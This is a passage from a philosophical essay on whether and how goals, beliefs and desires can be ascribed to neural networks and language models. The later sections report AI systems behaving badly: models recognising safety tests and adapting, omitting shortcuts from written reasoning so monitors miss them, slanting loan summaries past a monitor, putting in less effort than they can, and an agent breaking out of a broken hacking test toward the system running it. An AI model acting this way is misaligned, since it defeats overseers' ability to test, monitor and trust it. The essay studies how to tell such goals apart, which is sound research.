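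### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers has a more ambitious aim, which he calls propositional interpretability. Its central challenge is "thought logging", which means building a system that records another system's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record a goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of leading to a win, and then a goal of making that move.

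The log could be based on facts about what happens inside the system and about its history and surroundings, the same kinds of facts that Lewis's interpreter could use. Chalmers doesn't require the system to contain sentences in a language of thought.

Current methods are some way from producing such a log. Chalmers discusses a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 features were active at a time. One was active for text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But a list of active concepts doesn't show how they fit together. For example, the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". The list also doesn't show whether the system believes a proposition, wants it to be true or is merely considering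 it. Another feature was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a model might flatter someone without having flattery as a goal, just as a person can.

Chalmers identifies goals by the principle that, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. He thinks this is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire. So although his interpreter has much more evidence than Davidson's, whether a state counts as a goal still depends on its connection with action.

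### Why inner states need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't identify beliefs, desires or intentions by studying inner states in isolation. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. What makes an inner state a belief, a desire or an intention is its role in what the system does.
2. States of different kinds can play the same role in some contexts and different roles in others.
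3. So to find out which kind a state is, researchers have to observe how the system behaves in many contexts.

Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer may treat her client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it. A probe using only courtroom data could find a state that guides everything she says about the case, but couldn't show whether that state was belief or acceptance. Someone would have to see whether she still treated him as innocent in private, or changed her mind when new evidence appeared.

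A language model writing a rhyming couplet may settle on "hat" as its last word while "cat" also influences how it writes the line. Friedman and Duede argue that the model could still be committed to "hat" as a person with a real intention would be, because people often carry out one plan in a way that leaves another open. The influence of "cat" could be a sign of good planning, and a study of one couplet can't settle whether the model has such a commitment.

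They also borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field, and change their signals when another fish comes near. Researchers first studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces much more localised signals. They then tried localised signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

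The argument is persuasive as a warning about probes, but it is weaker against interventions, because an intervention is also an experiment on behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that treating behavioural and mechanistic research as opposites is misleading, because researchers find mechanisms partly by disturbing them and observing what happens.

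It also doesn't follow that behaviour is enough, as the comparison between the planner and the table of 9,900 moves showed. A state's role includes its effects on other inner states, so two systems can behave the same way even though their states have different roles.

### Many mechanisms and different surroundings

The same goal can depend on different mechanisms in different systems, which philosophers call multiple realisability. One network might find cheese by planning a route and another by following a few simple rules. Quine made a similar point when he doubted that one neural formula could cover everyone's perceptions of rain.

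A discovery about one model may not apply to others. Gilg and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to be sadistic and compared it with the ordinary model. A probe for one model's preferences was almost useless on the other. Someone who had learned to recognise a preference in the first model would have had to use the second model's choices to learn to recognise one there.

Goals can be multiply realisable and still leave traces inside a system. Each network has a mechanism that explains its behaviour, and researchers can find it one network at a time. There may be several correct ways to describe that mechanism. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without assuming that only one level is real. They suggest judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does.

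Another difficulty is that what a state represents may depend partly on things outside the system, a view called externalism. Chalmers illustrates it with Hilary Putnam's story of a planet where a different substance, XYZ, looks and behaves just like water. A person on Earth has beliefs about water, while an exact double on the other planet has beliefs about XYZ.

The same could happen with a trained model. If an engineer connected a copy of the maze network to a warehouse robot whose camera showed parcels the way the game showed cheese, the copy could have the same activations and choose the same moves, but its channels would now track parcels. Nobody could tell from the activations alone that one system was looking for cheese and the other for parcels.

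Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They take this to show that a goal need not be completely encoded inside the system. But if the mouse would go to a yellow block just as readily, "something yellow" is the better description of its goal.

Chalmers suggests that an interpreter can either include facts about a system's surroundings or describe its state in terms that don't depend on them, such as "the clear liquid around here". The second kind of description is usually enough to predict what the system will do next, but to say whether the outcome will be cheese or a parcel, the interpreter also has to know where the system is.

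### When inner evidence should prevail

Suppose a model behaves well in every test, and researchers find an internal state that tracks whether it is being tested. When they set this state to the value it normally has outside tests, the model starts to sabotage its task. The researchers would then have good reason to doubt that the model has the goal its past behaviour suggested. Inner evidence can be especially valuable here, because they may have no ordinary way to build a test that the model doesn't detect as a test.

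They would still have to be careful, since changing activations can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. The sabotage would be stronger evidence if several different interventions led to it, or if the model later did the same thing without intervention.

Inner evidence can also help us choose between some ascriptions that fit all the observed behaviour. For example, it could show whether a mouse's detector responds to the colour of cheese or its shape, before anyone tests the mouse with cheese of a different colour. But it can't help us choose between "the coin" and "an undetached part of the coin", because any state that tracks one also tracks the other.

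Conflicting evidence from inside an agent and from its behaviour is easiest to reconcile when the behavioural record is short. If researchers found a state that they took to mean "get the coin" in an agent that had just run past a coin, the agent might still want the coin but have failed to see it. If the agent never took a coin under any conditions, even when it could see one within easy reach and had nothing else to pursue, the researchers would have no reason to keep calling that state a desire for the coin.

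## Goals in language models

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which steered one figure through one game, a language model can help one person with a poem, play chess against another and play a villain for a third, all at the same time and with the same parameters. So before we can say what goals a language model has, we have to decide what those goals would belong to.

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of text. They then usually train it on ratings of its answers, which turns it into something like a helpful assistant.

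### What the goal would belong to

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers rejects the model's parameters as the interlocutor because they are only numbers and do nothing until a computer runs them. He also rejects the computer, because companies spread one conversation over several machines and run many conversations on each. A company can also switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to replace the interlocutor. That leaves what Chalmers calls a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the record of the conversation from the previous one.

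*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* gives Chalmers's comparison of a thread with the shopping cart on a retailer's website. The cart is real, and a customer can fill and check it, even though machines around the world implement it. Similarly, running on many machines may not make a thread too insubstantial to want anything.

His argument against the parameters seems too quick. A dry lump of sugar isn't doing anything either, but it is still soluble. A better reason is that one set of parameters can serve conflicting goals. Suppose a model plays both sides of a chess game in two separate conversations, trying to win as White in one and as Black in the other. If these goals belonged to the parameters, the parameters would have both the goal that White wins and the goal that Black wins. Ascribing each goal to its own conversation avoids this conflict.

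Congdon doubts that threads are unified enough to have goals. Some services send different messages in one conversation to different models, and he expects that even alternating between two models token by token would produce coherent text. A user can also tell the assistant to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The thread continues, but little of the interlocutor seems to be left. This example shows that a thread's goals can change abruptly, not that they belong to something other than the thread. We may therefore need to specify which part of the conversation an ascription covers.

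Some tendencies last longer than a conversation. Developers train an assistant to have a certain character, which appears in millions of conversations. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss whether such characters have beliefs, desires and intentions. The philosopher Jonathan Birch says they don't, because several models may help simulate a character in one conversation, so the character exists only in the user's mind. Keeling and Street disagree and treat characters as real patterns. On Dennett's criterion, they are right that the number of models behind a character doesn't matter, as long as assuming a single character helps predict the text.

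It seems best to ascribe a goal at the level where the pattern of behaviour appears. If an assistant flatters people in every conversation, flattery is a tendency of the trained character, whereas the goal of fixing a bug in somebody's program belongs to one conversation and ends with it. List similarly holds that agency belongs to the whole running system and not to the device underneath, just as a person, not the person's brain, makes choices.

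### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. In their example, a game of twenty questions, the model generates a reply claiming to have thought of an object, answers the player's questions and finally names the object. If the player regenerates the last answer, the model may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Someone who had an object in mind would name the same one each time, so the model had not settled on an object, despite the claim in its first reply.

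*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes wants in much the same way. A model begins a text without committing to any particular set of beliefs. As the text grows, the model narrows down the beliefs, desires and intentions that the text's author could have, if the text had one.

A goal can be harmful even if it is only part of a role. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot playing a character desperate to survive could do as much damage as a person who really is desperate.

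We don't say that an actor playing a murderer wants to kill anyone, because other aims, such as earning a living, explain his performance. He would drop the part if the theatre caught fire. We can likewise ask what would make a model drop a part, and what it would do then. If a model playing a poisoner breaks off to help when the user seems to have swallowed something dangerous, the assistant's aims explain more of the conversation than the poisoner's do. If nothing would make the model break off, no other aims explain the performance, and we can use the poisoner's goal to predict what comes next.

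Evidence from inside models suggests that roles affect a model's internal representations as well as its output. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the preference vector they had found in the model came to indicate a preference for harmful tasks. Congdon takes this kind of reversal as a reason not to talk of beliefs at all, because a state that one prompt can invert looks more like a prediction about the context than a belief. But ascribing a goal that lasts only as long as its context can still help predict behaviour within that context.

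### Desires and quasi-desires

One view is that a language model, like a library, passes on what people have written and doesn't want anything. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view up to a point. They argue that even a sentence nobody has written before can get its meaning from the human texts in the model's training data. New names are a problem for this view. A model asked to invent a name for a historical figure might call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" and tell a story about him. No earlier text used that name for Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited its reference. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it, which a library doesn't have.

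One could reply that the reader's understanding gives the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising reply, but they argue against it by imagining a frog that evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before it rains. A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, but it wouldn't be a word. They conclude that the invented names are some evidence that models have intentions. This evidence is fairly weak, since we could instead give up the theory that naming requires an intention.

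Interpretationism provides a more direct argument. On this view, the quality of an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires depends on its accuracy, its power to make predictions in many independently specified circumstances, and how easily we can derive those predictions. The claim that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground lacks this predictive power, because we can't tell in advance when the apple will want this.

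Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of Lu's features. The model answers that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation would refer to the training data and billions of parameters, and nobody could use it to predict the answer. We can explain the answer much more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor and knows what professors do. If the model then invents the detail that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald would stop ascribing this belief to the model only if its further answers about Lu contradicted one another too badly.

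The example is persuasive evidence that the model has beliefs, but it does little to show that the model wants anything. To show that, we would need to see the model change its methods to reach the same result.

Chalmers avoids the dispute about whether interpretationism is true. He says that a system has a *quasi-desire* for something if we can interpret its behaviour, under a suitable scheme, as showing a desire for it. Interpretationists define desire itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. He says that quasi-desires are easy to have and may not be mental states at all. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-desires to cover the whole flat.

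Quasi-beliefs may be enough for a programmer. If a coding assistant quasi-believes that it is writing for Linux, it will call the wrong functions on a Windows machine, and the programmer can correct it without first settling what beliefs are. Congdon objects that such terms apply too easily to be interesting. Even ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that replied by turning people's remarks into questions, would quasi-desire to know more about them. Lederman and Mahowald answer that a list of ELIZA's stock responses predicts what it will say, including its mistakes, better than any desire does.

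List keeps the ordinary word but, unlike Dennett, treats successful interpretation only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. He also says that a state such as an intention controls an action when the system would not have acted that way without the intention, and would have acted that way with the same intention in other similar circumstances.

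We can apply List's test to a language model. If we think the model recommends a hotel because it is trying to save the user money, we can raise the hotel's price, or tell the model that the user doesn't mind what it costs, and see whether the recommendation changes. If the model recommends the same hotel regardless, the supposed goal made no difference to the recommendation.

### Too many minds

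DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. This old objection also arises for the lectern and the thermostat, but language makes it more pressing. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that people readily see pursuit and fear in a film of moving triangles and circles. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for a similar effect of fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Better dialogue might only strengthen the illusion.

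This is a good reason to distrust the impression a chatbot makes. Language models are especially misleading because their training data consists largely of people expressing what they want. A sentence like "I really want to help" is roughly what we would expect from a model whether or not it has that goal. But the objection has less force against an ascription that someone has tested. Lederman and Mahowald's criteria don't depend on how a conversation feels, and they count against ELIZA even if it fools its users. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that we can ascribe mental states to animals without supposing that they work exactly as ours do.

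### Representation and action

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models represent the world and, separately, whether they are disposed to act on goals.

They go through the main theories of representation, which variously require that an internal state carry information, that it cause behaviour, that the system reason with it sensibly, that its structure mirror what it stands for, or that a selection process have produced it. They think language models do well on all of these. Their main example is the Othello network, which learned the game from lists of moves alone. Probes read the board from its activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. In one experiment, researchers left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the network played just as well in those games, which it can't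 have memorised.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether language models can act. They reject the complaint that a model can't act because it only produces text, since a person who could act only by typing would still have desires. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-4 tended to ask for less as the responder if it had already played the proposer. They take such results to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other players. That may be so, but since GPT-4's demands depended on which role it had played earlier, it could also just be reacting to whatever is in the conversation.

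Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, are better evidence. They break a large task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. This is the kind of behaviour Bennett asked for before ascribing wants.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about ascribing goals to language agents. The user sets the agent's goal, each session begins without memories of the last, and training may have produced only a set of tendencies with no clear order among them. The first two don't seem very serious. An employee can have the goal of finishing a report because a manager asked for it, and someone with severe amnesia can still want a drink. The third is a real difficulty, because there may be no single goal that the agent's various actions serve.

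Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. A slight change in the wording of a question can change what a model does, which makes it hard to say that the model was pursuing anything in particular. One reply is that each conversation produces a different agent with its own goals, as in the chess example. This could explain differences between conversations, but not inconsistency within one. Their other reply is that a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind the varying answers. That could be true, but one can explain almost any answer as an attempt to please. Testing the suggestion requires a case where pleasing the user and some rival aim call for different answers.

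Language models can also form part of a larger program that stores goals explicitly. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has files in plain English that record what it has seen and what it wants, and the program passes the relevant parts to a language model, which plans the agent's day. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there and used their suggestions.

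These agents store the token that Fodor demanded as readable English text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that nearly every theory of desire they consider allows such agents to have desires. But the token matters only because of how the rest of the system uses it, as with the mouse program that stored the name of its target.

### Whether the preferences are stable

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's preferences fit together. They described pairs of outcomes to language models, asked which outcome each model preferred, and repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order. They then looked for a utility function that would account for the answers. In their method each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

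P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

The formula matters because it can be used to predict some choices from others. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a spread of 1. A model should then choose the best over the middle one 76% of the time, the middle one over the worst 76% of the time, and the best over the worst 92% of the time. There would be no reason to expect the 92% figure from a model without consistent preferences.

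Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more consistent choices between outcomes, and that a single utility function fitted those choices better. This is evidence of a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because the function summarizes a long list of choices with one number per outcome.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, varied the format of survey questions about cultural values. They found that the models' answers changed a great deal, so small changes in method could change what a survey seemed to show.

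The two findings are compatible. One utility function can fit a model's answers to one kind of question very well, and a different function can fit its answers when the question is reworded. For example, a model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time when researchers present the options in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues treat such a model as indifferent between the outcomes. But an indifferent person has compared the options, and the model may simply pick the first one without comparing them.

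Forced choices also leave out the answer "neither", and a model may state a preference without acting on it. Everitt and colleagues found that models often put less effort into a task than their abilities allow, which illustrates the difference. To show that a model's preference for an outcome matters, researchers would have to fit the utilities to one set of questions, then use them to predict the model's answers to reworded questions and its behavior in practical tasks.

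Chalmers thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if a model has none on subjects where its answers conflict. The same approach works for goals. A model may try to finish a programming task however the request is worded, but change its answer about which of two paintings should survive a fire when the options are reordered. We can then ascribe to it the goal of finishing the task, but not the goal of saving a particular painting.

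### Harder to read than a dog

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why the intentional stance is harder to use on a language model than on an animal. They accept Dennett's approach and treat beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle, in which knowing two sides often lets us work out the third.

Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. We already know roughly what dogs want, so we can investigate what this one believes. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, it is probably whining out of habit.

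We are unsure about both what a language model believes and what it wants. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's goals in most situations, but nobody has a similar list for models. Guessing that a model wants to reduce its training loss is no better than guessing that a dog wants to spread its genes.

A model's beliefs also depend much more on context. An experimenter can easily change what the dog sees, but changing a prompt may alter what the model believes, make it play a role, or give it a reason to lie, and all three can lead to the same words. Smith and colleagues find it unclear whether a model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception intends to deceive anyone or is only following an instruction to play a role.

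It is also hard to tell from conversation alone whether a model is lying. The best evidence that someone is lying is often that they act against what they say. A chatbot that only talks can contradict itself, but there is no more reason to take one statement as its belief than the other. Smith and colleagues therefore see some promise in studying agents that edit files or use other tools.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to get a message past the monitor, or it might only have had a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. Smith and colleagues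 expect that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could settle the question.

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, think researchers have often skipped such investigation. They compare studies of whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue aims of their own, with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers who worked closely with the apes collected impressive anecdotes and described the animals in human terms. Later analysis suggested that the best-known chimpanzee, Nim, was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming also relies on anecdotes, and that it has too few control conditions and too little theory about what would count as scheming.

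The criticism is fair, but it doesn't rule out mentalistic language. A rival explanation undermined the claims about Nim by predicting the record better, and the same kind of comparison could support a claim about a model. A researcher who says that a model hid its work to avoid correction should also run the test with nothing for the model to hide, and again with nobody who might correct it. If the model does the same thing in all three cases, "to avoid correction" adds nothing to the description.

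### Tests that a model recognises

These comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening. A model may also notice that it is being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI's newer models can often do so, and inconsistent data or replies from software tools can reveal a test.

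Suppose a model behaves perfectly in a hundred tests. Its goal may be to behave well, or it may have a different goal and behave well when it suspects it is being tested. Both explanations predict the same hundred results, much as "get the coin" and "get to the end" predicted the same results in CoinRun's training levels.

Comparing cases where the model suspects a test with cases where it doesn't is difficult if the model nearly always considers the possibility, because there are few cases of the second kind. However, a model can consider the possibility without believing it, and doing so may not change its behaviour. If the model considered the possibility just as often in ordinary use, its behaviour in tests would also be a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere. To settle these questions, researchers need records of real work as well as better tests. They can also try to change the internal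 states that track whether the model is in a test, though the results of such changes need to be interpreted with the usual caution.

### Reasons that a model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer a direct way to learn their aims. If a model writes that it will edit the tests because it can't fix the program, we have a good explanation of why it edited them. Smith and colleagues agree that when a model states an intention to deceive, it is usually clear how to classify its behavior.

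A model's written reasoning is much weaker evidence about its aims when it leaves an aim out than when it mentions one. Smith and colleagues warn that basing a model's rewards on its written reasoning might unintentionally teach it to obscure that reasoning. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them. Its developers then accidentally penalise it for mentioning shortcuts, and in the next 100 tasks it takes 40 again but mentions only 10. Anyone who judged the model's aims by its reasoning alone would wrongly think that it had improved.

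Training makes penalized behavior less likely, and here that includes writing about shortcuts. It could therefore make this model mention the shortcuts it takes less often, and we wouldn't need to suppose that the model had decided or wanted to hide anything. Written reasoning is also behavior, and training can change it separately from the model's other behavior. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

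A model's admission that it meant to cheat is therefore stronger evidence about its goals than a denial. A model is unlikely to write out a detailed plan to cheat and then carry it out by accident, though it may be playing a part. But we would expect a harmless explanation from a model with harmless aims, from a model trained not to mention its harmful aims, and from a model whose explanation had little to do with its action.

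### Persistence or a contrary aim

Some incidents fit two quite different ascriptions of goals. AISI gave a model a test of its hacking skills, but a mistake in the set-up made the test impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the system running the test. This set off a security alert, but did no damage and leaked no information.

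Perhaps the model's only goal was to finish the task, and it was too persistent: when no permitted method worked, it treated the limits on what it could do as further obstacles. Or perhaps its goal was to gain access to the testing system for some other purpose, and the task gave it an opportunity. We can't tell from the incident which explanation is right, because the task was impossible to complete honestly, so even a model whose only goal was to finish it would have had a reason to try to break in.

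Experimenters could repeat the test in a sealed copy of the environment and change one thing at a time.

| Change to the test | If the model only wants to finish the task | If it wants access for another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Make the task solvable by permitted means | It solves the task and leaves the testing system alone | It still tries to get in |
| Accept "this can't be done" as a complete answer | It gives that answer and stops | It may give that answer, but keeps trying to get in |
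| Offer a way in that doesn't help with the task | It ignores the offer | It takes the offer |

The experimenters would also have to state the limits plainly, in case the model had misunderstood what it was allowed to do. The goal of "finishing the task" could mean either solving the problem or just getting the test to record a success. To tell these apart, the experimenters could give the model a task it can easily solve, but leave a flaw in the scoring that would record a success for no work.

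If the model passed all these tests, persistence would be the better explanation. But a model whose only goal is to finish its task can still do serious harm when the task is impossible. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) concerns a separate incident, in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The two explanations would call for different remedies. Training a model to stop and report that it is stuck should help if it is too persistent, but would do little if it sought access for another purpose.

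A model might also leave the testing system alone because it recognised the repeated tests. The results would be more convincing if the model had behaved the same way in ordinary work, where tasks sometimes turn out to be impossible without having been set up as tests.
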